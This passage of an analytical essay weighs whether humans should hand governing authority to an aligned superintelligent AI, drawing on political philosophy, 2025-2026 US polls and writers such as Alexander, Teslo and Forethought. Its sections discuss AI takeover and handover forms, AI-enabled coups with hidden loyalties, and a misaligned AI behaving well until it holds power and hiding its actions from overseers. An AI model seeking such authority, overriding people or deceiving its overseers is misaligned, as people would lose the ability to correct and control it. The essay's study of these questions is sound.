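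Even believers can disagree about what the text implies. The passage in Genesis gives humans dominion over fish, birds, livestock and the earth, but it doesn't cover how people should govern one another. In the First Book of Samuel, the Israelites ask for a king. Samuel warns that a king will take their sons, their fields and a tenth of their grain, and that God won't answer when they cry out. They insist, and God tells Samuel to give them a king.

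### A people that votes for an AI ruler

Suppose after years of open debate, 80% of the world's adults vote to give an aligned AI final authority. Premise 3 looks false in this case, because the AI would be carrying out people's choice.

If people vote to let an AI govern them, a lot depends on whether they can change their minds. If they vote again every ten years on whether to keep the AI, they have delegated power but kept the final say, and the argument from self-determination gives no reason to object, provided the later votes are real. They might not be, because after twenty years the AI could be running the schools and selecting the news, and hardly anyone would remember how to govern without it.

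Philosophers disagree about whether consent can make a permanent transfer of power binding. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who agree to set up a sovereign must accept everything it does as their own act and cannot later withdraw their agreement. Mill disagreed in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he considered a man who sells himself into slavery and wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". He held that a person's voluntary choices should be respected for the sake of his liberty, which this choice would give up.

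Mill's slave gives up only his own freedom, whereas the 80% would also be giving up the freedom of the 20% who voted no. Democracies often bind minorities, but the losers can usually hope to win a later vote, and here there would be no later vote. In November 1852 the French voted to turn their republic into an empire, by about 97% on the official count. They were rid of Napoleon III in 1870, after the Prussians captured him at Sedan, but voters who regretted handing power to a superintelligent AI could not count on an outside power to remove it.

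Someone who values self-rule for its own sake could accept or reject a vote to give an AI permanent power. The vote is enough if self-rule only requires that people make this choice, but not if they must also keep choosing afterwards, as Mill thought. Someone who values self-rule as a safeguard cares less about the vote than the evidence on the AI. She would reject a permanent transfer to an unproven AI even if the vote were unanimous, because nobody could correct a mistake. She could accept the transfer if the AI were somehow certain never to go wrong.

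Nobody is currently offering such a vote. Teslo writes that it is difficult to see how handover would involve the consent of most of humanity. Lovely asked Amodei whether any country's public would choose to allow recursive self-improvement if a citizens' assembly or a referendum decided the matter. A vote in favour might make handover legitimate, but the possibility of such a vote does not legitimise a handover that happens without one.

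### An AI that would prevent a catastrophe

Mills says that Amodei and others think refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show the cars are safer, people should drive much less or not at all.

The comparison is weak as evidence. Engineers can compare crash rates over millions of journeys, but there is only one human civilisation, so nobody can compare failure rates under human and AI rule. The case is much harder to dismiss as a question of principle. Suppose that under human rule there is a 10% chance this century of an engineered plague that kills everyone, and that an AI with final authority would reduce it to 0.1%. All three premises could be true, and people might still have to accept the AI's authority, because extinction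 would also end self-determination.

For someone who sees self-rule as a safeguard, the answer also depends on the chance that AI rule itself goes irreversibly and fatally wrong. People should keep power if that chance is 20%, since handing it over would replace a 10% risk with one of about 20%, but they should hand it over if the chance is 1%. The break-even point is roughly 9.9%. Someone who also values self-rule for itself would want a bigger margin. If she would accept two extra percentage points of risk to keep it, she would hand over power only if the chance were below about 7.9%. Someone who refused to hand over power at any level of risk would have to prefer letting everyone die to living under a good ruler, a view few people hold.

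The argument from self-determination is weakest where the danger falls on people who never agreed to it. An adult may refuse treatment that would save her life, and most doctors will respect her decision. This seems to support Nkrumah's motto, because it shows that people can reasonably prefer a danger they have chosen to safety on someone else's terms. But the patient risks only herself, while a country that turned down protection from the plague would also risk its children and its neighbours. Even Mill allowed governments to use force to prevent harm to others.

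The numbers would most likely come from the AI or the company that built it, either of which may have something to gain. *All Watched Over* gives two precedents in which a real threat led to a loss of freedom. Soviet spies were operating in America in the McCarthy years, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. The paper concludes that, in hindsight, neither threat justified the loss. However, neither threat could have killed everyone, so the precedents give more reason to doubt a claimed emergency than to ignore a proven one.

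Altman has considered a smaller benefit, a cure for cancer. If the cure means that "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future", The Straits Times quotes him as saying, that is "a terrible sales pitch". Cancer kills about ten million people a year, and some of them might accept that loss in exchange for a cure. But the loss seems unnecessary, because a laboratory can have an AI look for a cure without letting it govern.

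Something similar may be true of the plague. To stop it, an AI might need to screen orders for synthetic DNA and close a laboratory within minutes, but it would not need to write the tax code or decide who settles Mars. For centuries, the Romans handled emergencies in a comparable way, by appointing a dictator who normally had to step down within six months. The arrangement depended on the emergency ending and the dictator giving up power, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. If new technology lets any skilled person make a plague, the danger won't pass after six months, so people would need to be able to remove the AI while it was still protecting them.

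## Which humans would decide, and what people say they want

If people must be able to remove an AI that protects them, someone has to control the off switch, and "humans should decide" leaves open who. According to Castro, Amodei wants AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", while Altman wants human control and international oversight. Neither position specifies whose votes count. The US Congress, the UN Security Council and a majority of the world's people could easily reach different decisions about the same AI.

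### Companies, governments and a world majority

The companies that build AI currently decide which systems to train, what to train them for and when to release them. They understand these systems better than anyone else, but that expertise doesn't give them the authority to make these decisions, and the people affected can't vote a company's managers out as they could an elected minister. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. He agreed that people should be angry with him, but said he lived in a bubble and "won't meet those people".

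A company could fairly respond to complaints about a bad chatbot by saying that it answers to its customers, who are free to leave. This response is weaker when the complaint is about superintelligence, because customers who cancel their subscriptions in protest will still live with its effects.

National governments have a better claim, at least where voters can remove them, and they can force companies to obey. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a decision in Washington to allow superintelligence would commit the other 96% without a vote. A government that fears a rival may also move faster than its own citizens want. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration has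 rejected a slowdown, which the president justified by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Elected governments may defy the polls, and sometimes should, but a citizen who wants "the people" to decide may not get that from her own government.

Deciding by world majority would remove the advantage of living in a powerful country, but no institution exists to count the world's votes. The UN General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same single vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and any of five countries can veto a Security Council resolution. Even if everyone's vote counted equally, small peoples could be outvoted every time. Icelanders, for example, could always lose votes on what an AI should teach children about religion. A world majority would therefore need limits on what it could decide, whether or not humanity can act as a single agent.

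### Everyone affected, including people not yet born

People can't vote on who should get a vote unless they already have a list of voters. The political theorist Robert Goodin discussed this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), starting from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

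Goodin showed that the obvious reading of the principle is circular. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a superintelligent AI, and a farmer in Peru will be affected only if it does. Whether she was entitled to a vote then depends on how the vote comes out. To avoid this, Goodin argued, the principle has to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. He accepted that this comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything.

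That looks absurd for a decision about a car park, but much less so for superintelligence, which could kill the farmer or cure her diseases. Goodin also considered more practical substitutes, such as making those who decide compensate the outsiders they harm. Compensation may be enough for a polluted river, but human extinction would leave no one to compensate.

Robert Nozick had already argued against the idea behind the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer deeply affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Being affected by a decision therefore does not always entitle someone to a say in it. The example gives the companies little support, because the woman has a right to decide about her own life, whereas a company that risks eight billion lives is deciding about other people's.

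Future people are affected too, perhaps more than anyone, and they can't vote. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, more people will be born in the next 63 years than are alive today. A trustee who cast one vote for each of them would outvote the living on every question, so whoever appointed the trustee would hold the real power. Wales has tried a more modest approach since 2016, with a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their work but can't overrule the government.

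A better way to respect future people may be to leave them decisions to make. A later generation could lift a ban on superintelligence, but it could not undo an extinction, and perhaps not a permanent handover. A ban would also have victims, including people who die of diseases that the AI might have cured. The argument therefore supports caution about irreversible choices, but it does not prove that waiting is always right.

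The principle also depends on interests rather than species. If AI systems turn out to have interests, anyone who has used the principle to extend the vote from Americans to all of humanity needs a separate reason to exclude those systems.

### Control by a few people

Human control could also end up as control by a handful of people, whichever of these groups started with it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how. Today even a dictator needs the cooperation of enough soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems that obeyed only him did all their work, their refusal to cooperate would not stop him. Strikes would lose much of their force, and he could replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

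This kind of loyalty can develop without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. Its military trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations they will carry out an illegal order. The head of an AI company could also have its AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use their strategic advice and weapons research against everyone else.

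Alignment doesn't remove this danger, because an AI can be perfectly aligned with one general. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this would take far more capable AI than existed then, and it didn't estimate how likely it was.

A human dictator with an AI army would not be better for his subjects than an AI ruler just because he is human. Under the argument from self-determination, people have a claim to direct their common affairs together, and he would override that claim for everyone but himself. He might well govern worse than an aligned AI, since he could be greedy or cruel. To be worth defending, a human-centred view therefore has to cover how widely people share authority, as well as whether humans hold it.

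A supporter of handover could go further and argue that advanced AI will concentrate power whatever anyone does, so the choice is between rule by a few humans and rule by an AI that serves everybody. But somebody has to build that AI and decide what serving everybody means, and if power is already concentrated, the same few humans will do both. The rest of humanity would need a share of control over the AI's design to trust it, and if they could get that, they might be able to share other kinds of power too.

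Forethought proposes ways of sharing power. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, while AI developers would audit their models for hidden loyalties. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections. That would be a reason to reject human authority itself only if no arrangement for sharing power could last.

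### Whom Americans trust to decide

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies in fourth place. Those who did worst on a quiz about what AI can do put AI companies first. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that the people Americans most trusted to regulate AI were experts independent of both government and the industry.

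Scientists have no obvious right to decide for everyone, since nobody elects them. Respondents may have been thinking about competence. People often trust doctors on vaccines without wanting them to set the health budget. The 2025 question was also about developing AI, so the answers don't show who people think should govern once the AI exists.

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports a USC Annenberg poll of 2,980 Americans, taken that October and published in November. In the poll, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 73% of people who use AI every day. On data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society, and 59% did not trust the national government at all. At least 35% must therefore have wanted more AI regulation from a government they did not trust at all on data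 centres. The published results do not cover rule by AI, and people could have said the government does too little for reasons as different as electricity bills and extinction.

In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People who agree that humans should control AI may still disagree about which humans should do so.

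### What Americans think of rule by AI

One item in the 2025 survey came close to asking about AI rule. Respondents were first told that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Then 65% rated the replacement of human decision-making as a good reason not to develop it, and 66% said the same of possible human extinction. These similar shares don't mean that people think the two are equally bad, because respondents rated each reason separately and never had to choose between them.

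The best-known figure in the Future of Life Institute's survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is 64%. It is easy to misread as outright opposition to superhuman AI, but it combines two groups. About 30% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it once it had been shown to be safe and controllable.

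In September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. A voter who opposed companies building it might still accept a public laboratory doing so.

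The most direct evidence is a poll by Blue Rose Research that Teslo published on 28 November 2026. The firm asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies present as successes. In her summary, Teslo reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. She also reports that 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

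At least 14% of respondents objected to living under superintelligent AI but not to its existence, since only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. This fits the view of AI as an instrument. Answers about medicine suggest a similar distinction between using AI and obeying it. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found them open to AI doing a range of medical and administrative tasks, though most did not want it to work without human oversight.

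Teslo concludes that Americans reject even AI that has "gone right". That may be right, but respondents who are told about a benevolent AI ruler may doubt that it would be benevolent. Some may reject AI rule because they value self-rule for its own sake, and others only because they expect the AI to turn on people. None of the results above distinguishes between these reasons or shows whether people would prefer AI rule to a catastrophe that it would prevent.

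Question wording and location also limit what these results show. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys on general attitudes to AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the size of each group depended on the answer options. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it. Americans are only about 4% of humanity, so even a carefully sampled US survey can't establish what most people in the world want, and surveys elsewhere could give quite different results. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review that draws mainly on North America and Europe, warns against generalising from those regions.

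### Support for handover among people who work on AI safety

Teslo, who opposes handover because of its effect on self-determination, calls it an "alarmingly common vision of success", held even by some people who devote their working lives to humanity's survival. Her impression comes from conversations in San Francisco, which are good evidence that some people hold the view but weak evidence of how many. The people she met were not a random sample, and even if ten people in a random sample of 30 had supported handover, the margin of error would have been about 17 percentage points either way. Some of the people she met may also only prefer a handover to extinction.

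In an interview that Qureshi wrote up, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed AI researchers, recalls someone who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans. She doesn't think this belief is common in AI companies. She and Teslo could both be right, because Sun was talking about succession, which many supporters of handover reject, and people in AI companies are a different group from people in AI safety. If Teslo's impression is right, some people in AI safety favour a future that most Americans reject.

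### What experts disagree about

People who disagree about who should rule may differ in their values or in what they expect AI to do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) developed a way to tell such disagreements apart. They used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series popular with AI researchers. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value. The models also filled in premises that speakers left unstated, and 76% of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one of these.

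The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for contradictions between them. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. In the debate on existential risk, 40% of the roots were about causes and 26% about forecasts, while only 11% were about values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

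The debate on jobs was also mostly about forecasts and causes. Values mattered more in the debate on AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can count as real human connection. But that debate was small, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content. The corpus is a larger weakness, because one podcaster chose the guests and people often don't state their values. Koçak and colleagues also did not study the handover debate, so the 11% figure does not measure it. Some of that debate is about forecasts, such as whether anyone could verify that an AI is aligned. But two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether good government by a machine is worth the loss of self-rule, and more evidence about AI would not settle that disagreement.

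### Opinion and the right to decide

Polls can refute a claim that the public has agreed to something. If an American company said today that its customers' enthusiasm amounted to consent to AI rule, the Blue Rose results would be strong evidence against that claim. Governments can also use polls to anticipate resistance to a policy, and polls can show that people who use AI every day still want limits on it.

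Polls can't give anyone authority. Someone who answers a poll in two minutes hasn't weighed the alternatives or agreed to be bound by the result, and the pollster chose both the question and the respondents. Even if 60% of Americans told pollsters that they would welcome an AI ruler, no company would gain the right to install one. Majority opposition also doesn't prove that AI rule would be wrong, since majorities have supported slavery and opposed votes for women.

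Ireland's change to its abortion law shows the steps needed to turn public opinion into a binding decision. A citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen to be broadly representative, heard evidence over several months and recommended reform. Parliament debated the question and put it to a referendum in May 2018. About 66% voted for change. Polls had already shown support for reform, but only a referendum could change the constitution, and another could reverse the change if voters come to regret it.

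## The case for letting an aligned AI decide

Irish voters could settle their abortion law without proving that their decision was good, but supporters of handing control to an aligned AI care more about the quality of decisions. They argue that an AI that reliably served people, and judged far better than they do, would give them better lives than they could give themselves, so people who care about their own interests should put it in charge.

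Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended this view in October 2026 in *Against Against Handover*. He separates handover from succession, which critics tend to lump together. According to the investor Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, Alexander thinks almost everyone in AI safety rejects the idea that AI should rule at humanity's expense. But he finds it plausible that people could put their own interests first and still conclude that aligned AIs in control would serve those interests best.

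### The state as a provider of services

Alexander treats the state as a service provider, and people are used to automating services. Few passengers object to a metro train without a driver if it runs on time. Extended to government, the argument goes:

1. A state exists to provide services, such as defence, courts and clean water.
2. Whoever provides a service best for the people who use it should provide it.
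3. An aligned superintelligence would provide the state's services better than human officials.
4. So an aligned superintelligence should provide them.

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, though building such an AI and recognising it would be difficult in practice. Premise 2 is more controversial. Guests at a good hotel may get better service than they would at home, and few want to help choose the menu, but they chose the hotel and can leave. Flat owners also pay for services, such as cleaning and lift repairs, but they still meet every year to decide whether to spend their money on the roof or the garden.

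Governments provide services that everyone wants, and they also choose between priorities when people disagree. An AI could run the water supply as a service, because everyone wants clean water. But people disagree about whether to spend more on pensions or on schools, and someone has to settle that before anyone can say who would provide the best service.

### Five forms of handover

Alexander describes five forms of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most are named after familiar institutions, which suggest what the AI would control and what people would keep.

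The name "Kemalist AI" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of his secular state, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 before returning power to civilians. An AI guardian would presumably leave elections and everyday laws to people and step in only when they endangered the constitution. People would still make most political decisions, but the AI would have final authority. The Turkish precedent is a warning about how a guardian might use that power, since the officers who took over in 1960 set up a court that sentenced the prime minister to death, and he was hanged.

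The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supports handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, but doesn't think Claude is coherent enough to be president yet. As head of government, Claude would run the ministries and set policy. People would keep whatever checks they have on a human president, which in most democracies include a legislature, independent courts and another election.

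A Parliament of Angels would divide power among several AIs, so that one faulty system could not rule alone. People might kesome say in which AIs sat in it. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests requiring AIs from different companies to reach a consensus before acting. This would help only if the AIs had different faults. Twelve jurors who have all read the same false newspaper story can agree and still be wrong, and AIs trained on much the same text could have the same problem.

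In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI night watchman would control the use of force and leave people to run their schools, businesses and churches. Parekh lists this seemingly modest role just before God, possibly because nobody could remove an AI that held all the weapons.

In the God form, the AI would control everything, and people would keep whatever it chose to leave them. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this form. She quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they could simply prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Someone could reject this arrangement and still accept President Claude, because voters can remove a president.

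### Why an AI might rule better

Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons to expect better decisions from AI: virtue, intelligence and speed.

Evolution shaped human character with no regard for morality, whereas AI companies try to make AIs behave well, so AIs could in principle become far more honest and compassionate than any person. The blogger thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. But companies' good intentions don't guarantee good results. Many people are kind until they get power, and an AI's kindness in conversation likewise doesn't show how it would behave if it controlled an army.

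The argument from intelligence is about problems people have never faced, such as dividing resources in space without wasting most of them on competition. It also applies to morality. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, including slavery and the torture of prisoners, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. An AI that reflected carefully and changed its values in response to good arguments might notice mistakes that nearly everyone alive is making.

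Some threats could develop faster than any person can respond. This is a good reason to give AI emergency powers, but a weaker one for letting it govern in general. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that aligned AIs might slow progress down within a couple of weeks of a handover, since they would see that very rapid progress could cause human extinction. People usually expect progress to speed up, because a likely motive for a handover is the fear that their AIs would otherwise have too little time to deal with a rogue superintelligence or a rival laboratory. If the post is right, people could get part of the benefit by agreeing to slow down themselves, though a supporter of handover would doubt that they can agree.

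### Waiting until 2040

People who favour a handover can still want to postpone it. In 2025 the non-profit AI Futures Project warned of a disastrous AI race. The following year it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Teslo calls it the most concrete account of handover. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in the subtitle describes it as the "least bad plan" it knows of.

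Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants the delay to replace a race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to gain time to solve alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it.

Bentham's Bulldog is warier of delay, at least when it is meant to stop a handover, because it makes a handover less likely ever to happen. That is bad only if the handover would be good, and a decade of research would help people find out whether it would be. But the delay would also be risky, because two governments strong enough to hold back every AI developer for ten years might keep the technology for themselves.

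### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI alignment, proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would not arrange the world according to its own judgement of what is good.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would go against his instructions but get him what he wants. In the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition", "extrapolated" means that the AI works out what Fred would ask for if he knew what it knows. "Coherent" means that it acts for humanity only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, so if it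 foresaw a disaster, it could act on evidence too weak to justify redesigning society.

Yudkowsky saw that the method becomes riskier as it moves further from what people want now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone opened it. But suppose the AI calculates that people who fully understood the lives of animals would ban meat. Most people eat meat today, and many would regard a ban as the AI's decision, even if the calculation was right. Yudkowsky used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who supposedly has it. As the distance grows, the AI becomes less like a good assistant and starts to govern people by the wishes of imaginary versions of themselves.

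Nobody knows how to do the calculation, and people's extrapolated wishes might agree on very little. Yudkowsky intended the process as a starting point rather than a permanent constitution. It could replace itself with something better if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog would go further than Yudkowsky and have AI follow any objective moral truths, even where people would object. If there are none, the blogger wants AI to act on a compromise between the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of them would hold one theory, 30% another and 20% a third, the AI would decide as a parliament would with its seats divided among the theories in those proportions.

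On some moral theories, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller and much happier one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects that people would probably refuse to create the enormous population even if they learned that they objectively ought to, and counts this as a reason to let AI decide. An AI that overruled them would be serving morality rather than the people it governed, so this would not be a handover in the usual sense.

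### Raz and Estlund on the right to rule

Making better decisions is not enough to give anyone authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz explained when it might be, although he was writing about human authorities. According to his "normal justification thesis", a person normally has authority over someone else if following that person's directives would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz called this the service conception of authority, and it fits naturally with Alexander's view of the state.

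Suppose a woman with diabetes wants to stay healthy. Her doctor chooses the right dose of insulin 95% of the time, and she chooses it 80% of the time. If she follows the doctor only when she agrees, she always takes the dose she would have chosen herself, so she is still right only 80% of the time. For this reason, Raz held that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than count as one more consideration.

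If an aligned superintelligence took the doctor's place, and a whole society took the patient's, the argument would go:

1. An authority is legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by judging for themselves.
2. People would act better on their own reasons by following an aligned superintelligence in matters of government.
3. So an aligned superintelligence would have legitimate authority to govern.

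Raz's theory supports less than this. For him, authority depends on the person and the subject. A pharmacologist may have little reason to defer to the government about the safety of a drug, even though her neighbour has good reason to. An AI could therefore have authority over flood defences without having any over religion. *The Problem of Authority* (2006) also explicitly requires that acting on the right reasons be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. Friendship doesn't meet that condition, so an AI would have no authority over whom people befriend, even if it could choose better friends for them.

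Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never run, and had a new world record within a couple of days. If the goal was a faster run, Claude helped a great deal, but someone who wanted to become good at the game would have gained almost nothing. Supporters of handover have to show that government is more like insulin, which people want for its effect, than like a game they want to play for themselves.

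In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may be right about what you should have for lunch, for example, but she has no authority to make you eat it. Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others do. But he holds that coercive power needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who is wise.

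He thinks results matter too, and that part of democracy's authority comes from its tendency to do better than chance at finding good answers, in a way that people could generally accept. Supporters of handover could also draw on his theory. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who orders an able passenger to help the injured may have authority over him even if he refuses to consent, because refusing would be wrong. An AI that was the only means of stopping a plague might have authority on similar grounds. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the passengers are safe, and the AI's would presumably end when the plague was over.

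Anyone who uses Raz's theory to defend handover has to show that people would act better on their own reasons under the AI, and that in government this matters more than deciding for themselves. Estlund's supporters have to explain why a minority of 49% must obey a mistaken majority but not an AI that is right. Their best answer is probably that a vote gives everyone an equal share of power without ranking anyone's judgement. That answer would be harder to defend if the AI had been right for fifty years and nobody could offer a serious reason to doubt it.

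### How safe would a handover have to be?

The case for handing control to an AI depends heavily on *p*, the chance that it would rule badly. Suppose, for illustration, that continued human rule is worth 60 points, good AI rule 100 and bad AI rule 0, and that nobody can reverse the handover. A handover is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than human rule only if *p* is below 40%.

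Now suppose that people catch and reverse bad AI rule 80% of the time, which returns them to human rule, worth 60. Bad rule is then worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 on average instead of 0. The handover has the higher expected value if 100 × (1 − *p*) + 48*p* is more than 60, so the risk of bad rule that people could reasonably accept rises from 40% to about 77%.

If people also value ruling themselves, and that adds 20 points, human rule is worth 80. An irrevocable handover is then better only if the chance of bad rule is below 20%. Two people who agree on every fact but value self-rule differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions about an AI with a 30% chance of ruling badly.

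The assumption that people would catch and reverse 80% of the bad cases is probably too generous, because an AI clever enough to govern would also be good at hiding its actions. If they caught and reversed only 20%, the limit would be about 45%, barely higher than the limit for an irrevocable handover. Valuing bad rule at zero may also be too generous. If bad rule meant extinction or lasting misery and were valued at −200, the limit for an irrevocable handover would fall to about 13%, even if self-rule were worth nothing.

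Bentham's Bulldog would give human rule a much lower score. The blogger guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world. Human control would likely produce a world that nobody steered by any moral theory, and the blogger guesses that this would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, if the best possible world is worth 100, human rule is worth less than 1, so an irrevocable handover could be worthwhile even with a 99% chance of going wrong. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the guess about human rule, which someone who thinks ordinary human lives are already quite good has no reason to accept.

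The example also leaves out the choice to wait. Suppose the chance of bad rule is 30% today and would be 10% after ten more years of research, and the delay subtracts 5 points. An irrevocable handover today is worth 70, more than the 60 for permanent human rule. Waiting is worth 90 − 5 = 85, so a supporter of handover could accept all these numbers and still oppose a handover now.

Nobody knows *p*, and a single score also doesn't show who gains and who loses. An AI could average 100 by making most people very happy and a few very miserable.

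### Verifying that the AI is benevolent

Teslo doubts that people could ever determine whether an AI was benevolent. Alexander's condition, that people determine it to their own satisfaction, doesn't remove this doubt, because they could be satisfied and still be wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes several tests. The AI should behave well even in important situations where it could misbehave, or researchers should examine its internals closely enough to tell what it is trying to do. Its preferences should be stable, and it should be better at philosophy than the best humans. Before it governs anything larger, it should do well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company. Then, for a period, people should consult it but still make most of the important decisions themselves.

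Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is aligned, because an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it had power. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI is bad, that a good AI always passes a test of its behaviour and that a bad one passes 90% of the time. An AI that passes still has about a 28% chance of being bad. If researchers could also catch nine out of ten bad AIs by examining their internal workings, that chance would fall to about 4%. The case for handover therefore depends on tests that a bad AI can't pass just by behaving well.

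An AI that is supposed to correct people's moral mistakes would also be hard to check. If it recommends something that nearly everyone finds repugnant, it may have discovered a mistake, or it may be badly misaligned. The people checking it can't rely on their own moral views to tell which, since those are the views it is supposed to improve. Bentham's Bulldog would get some assurance that the AI is good at philosophy and then ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true, but an AI that is good at philosophy could still answer dishonestly.

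The blogger also says that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks verification is impossible in principle, but it doesn't support a handover in the next few years.

### Government without consent

Teslo also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in a society whose direction people no longer decide. Bentham's Bulldog replies that representative democracy is already a kind of handover, because voters let politicians make most decisions for them. Societies also don't let children vote, and nobody thinks doctors need a public vote to develop a cancer treatment.

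These comparisons show that people needn't make every decision themselves, but each includes a protection that a permanent handover would remove. Voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up, and patients can turn down treatment.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that if it would be wrong to take decisions away from people, an AI that was better at moral reasoning would know this and leave the decisions to them. It might govern so lightly that most people hardly noticed. But then people would make their own decisions only for as long as the AI thought they should, which puts them in the position of the slave with the kindly master.

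The blogger also suggests a compromise in which humans control the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. That would protect much of what people care about if they could enforce the deal. Another argument is that future digital minds could vastly outnumber people and would deserve political rights. That is a reason to give AI authority for its own sake, so it supports something closer to succession.

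### Mistakes that nobody can undo

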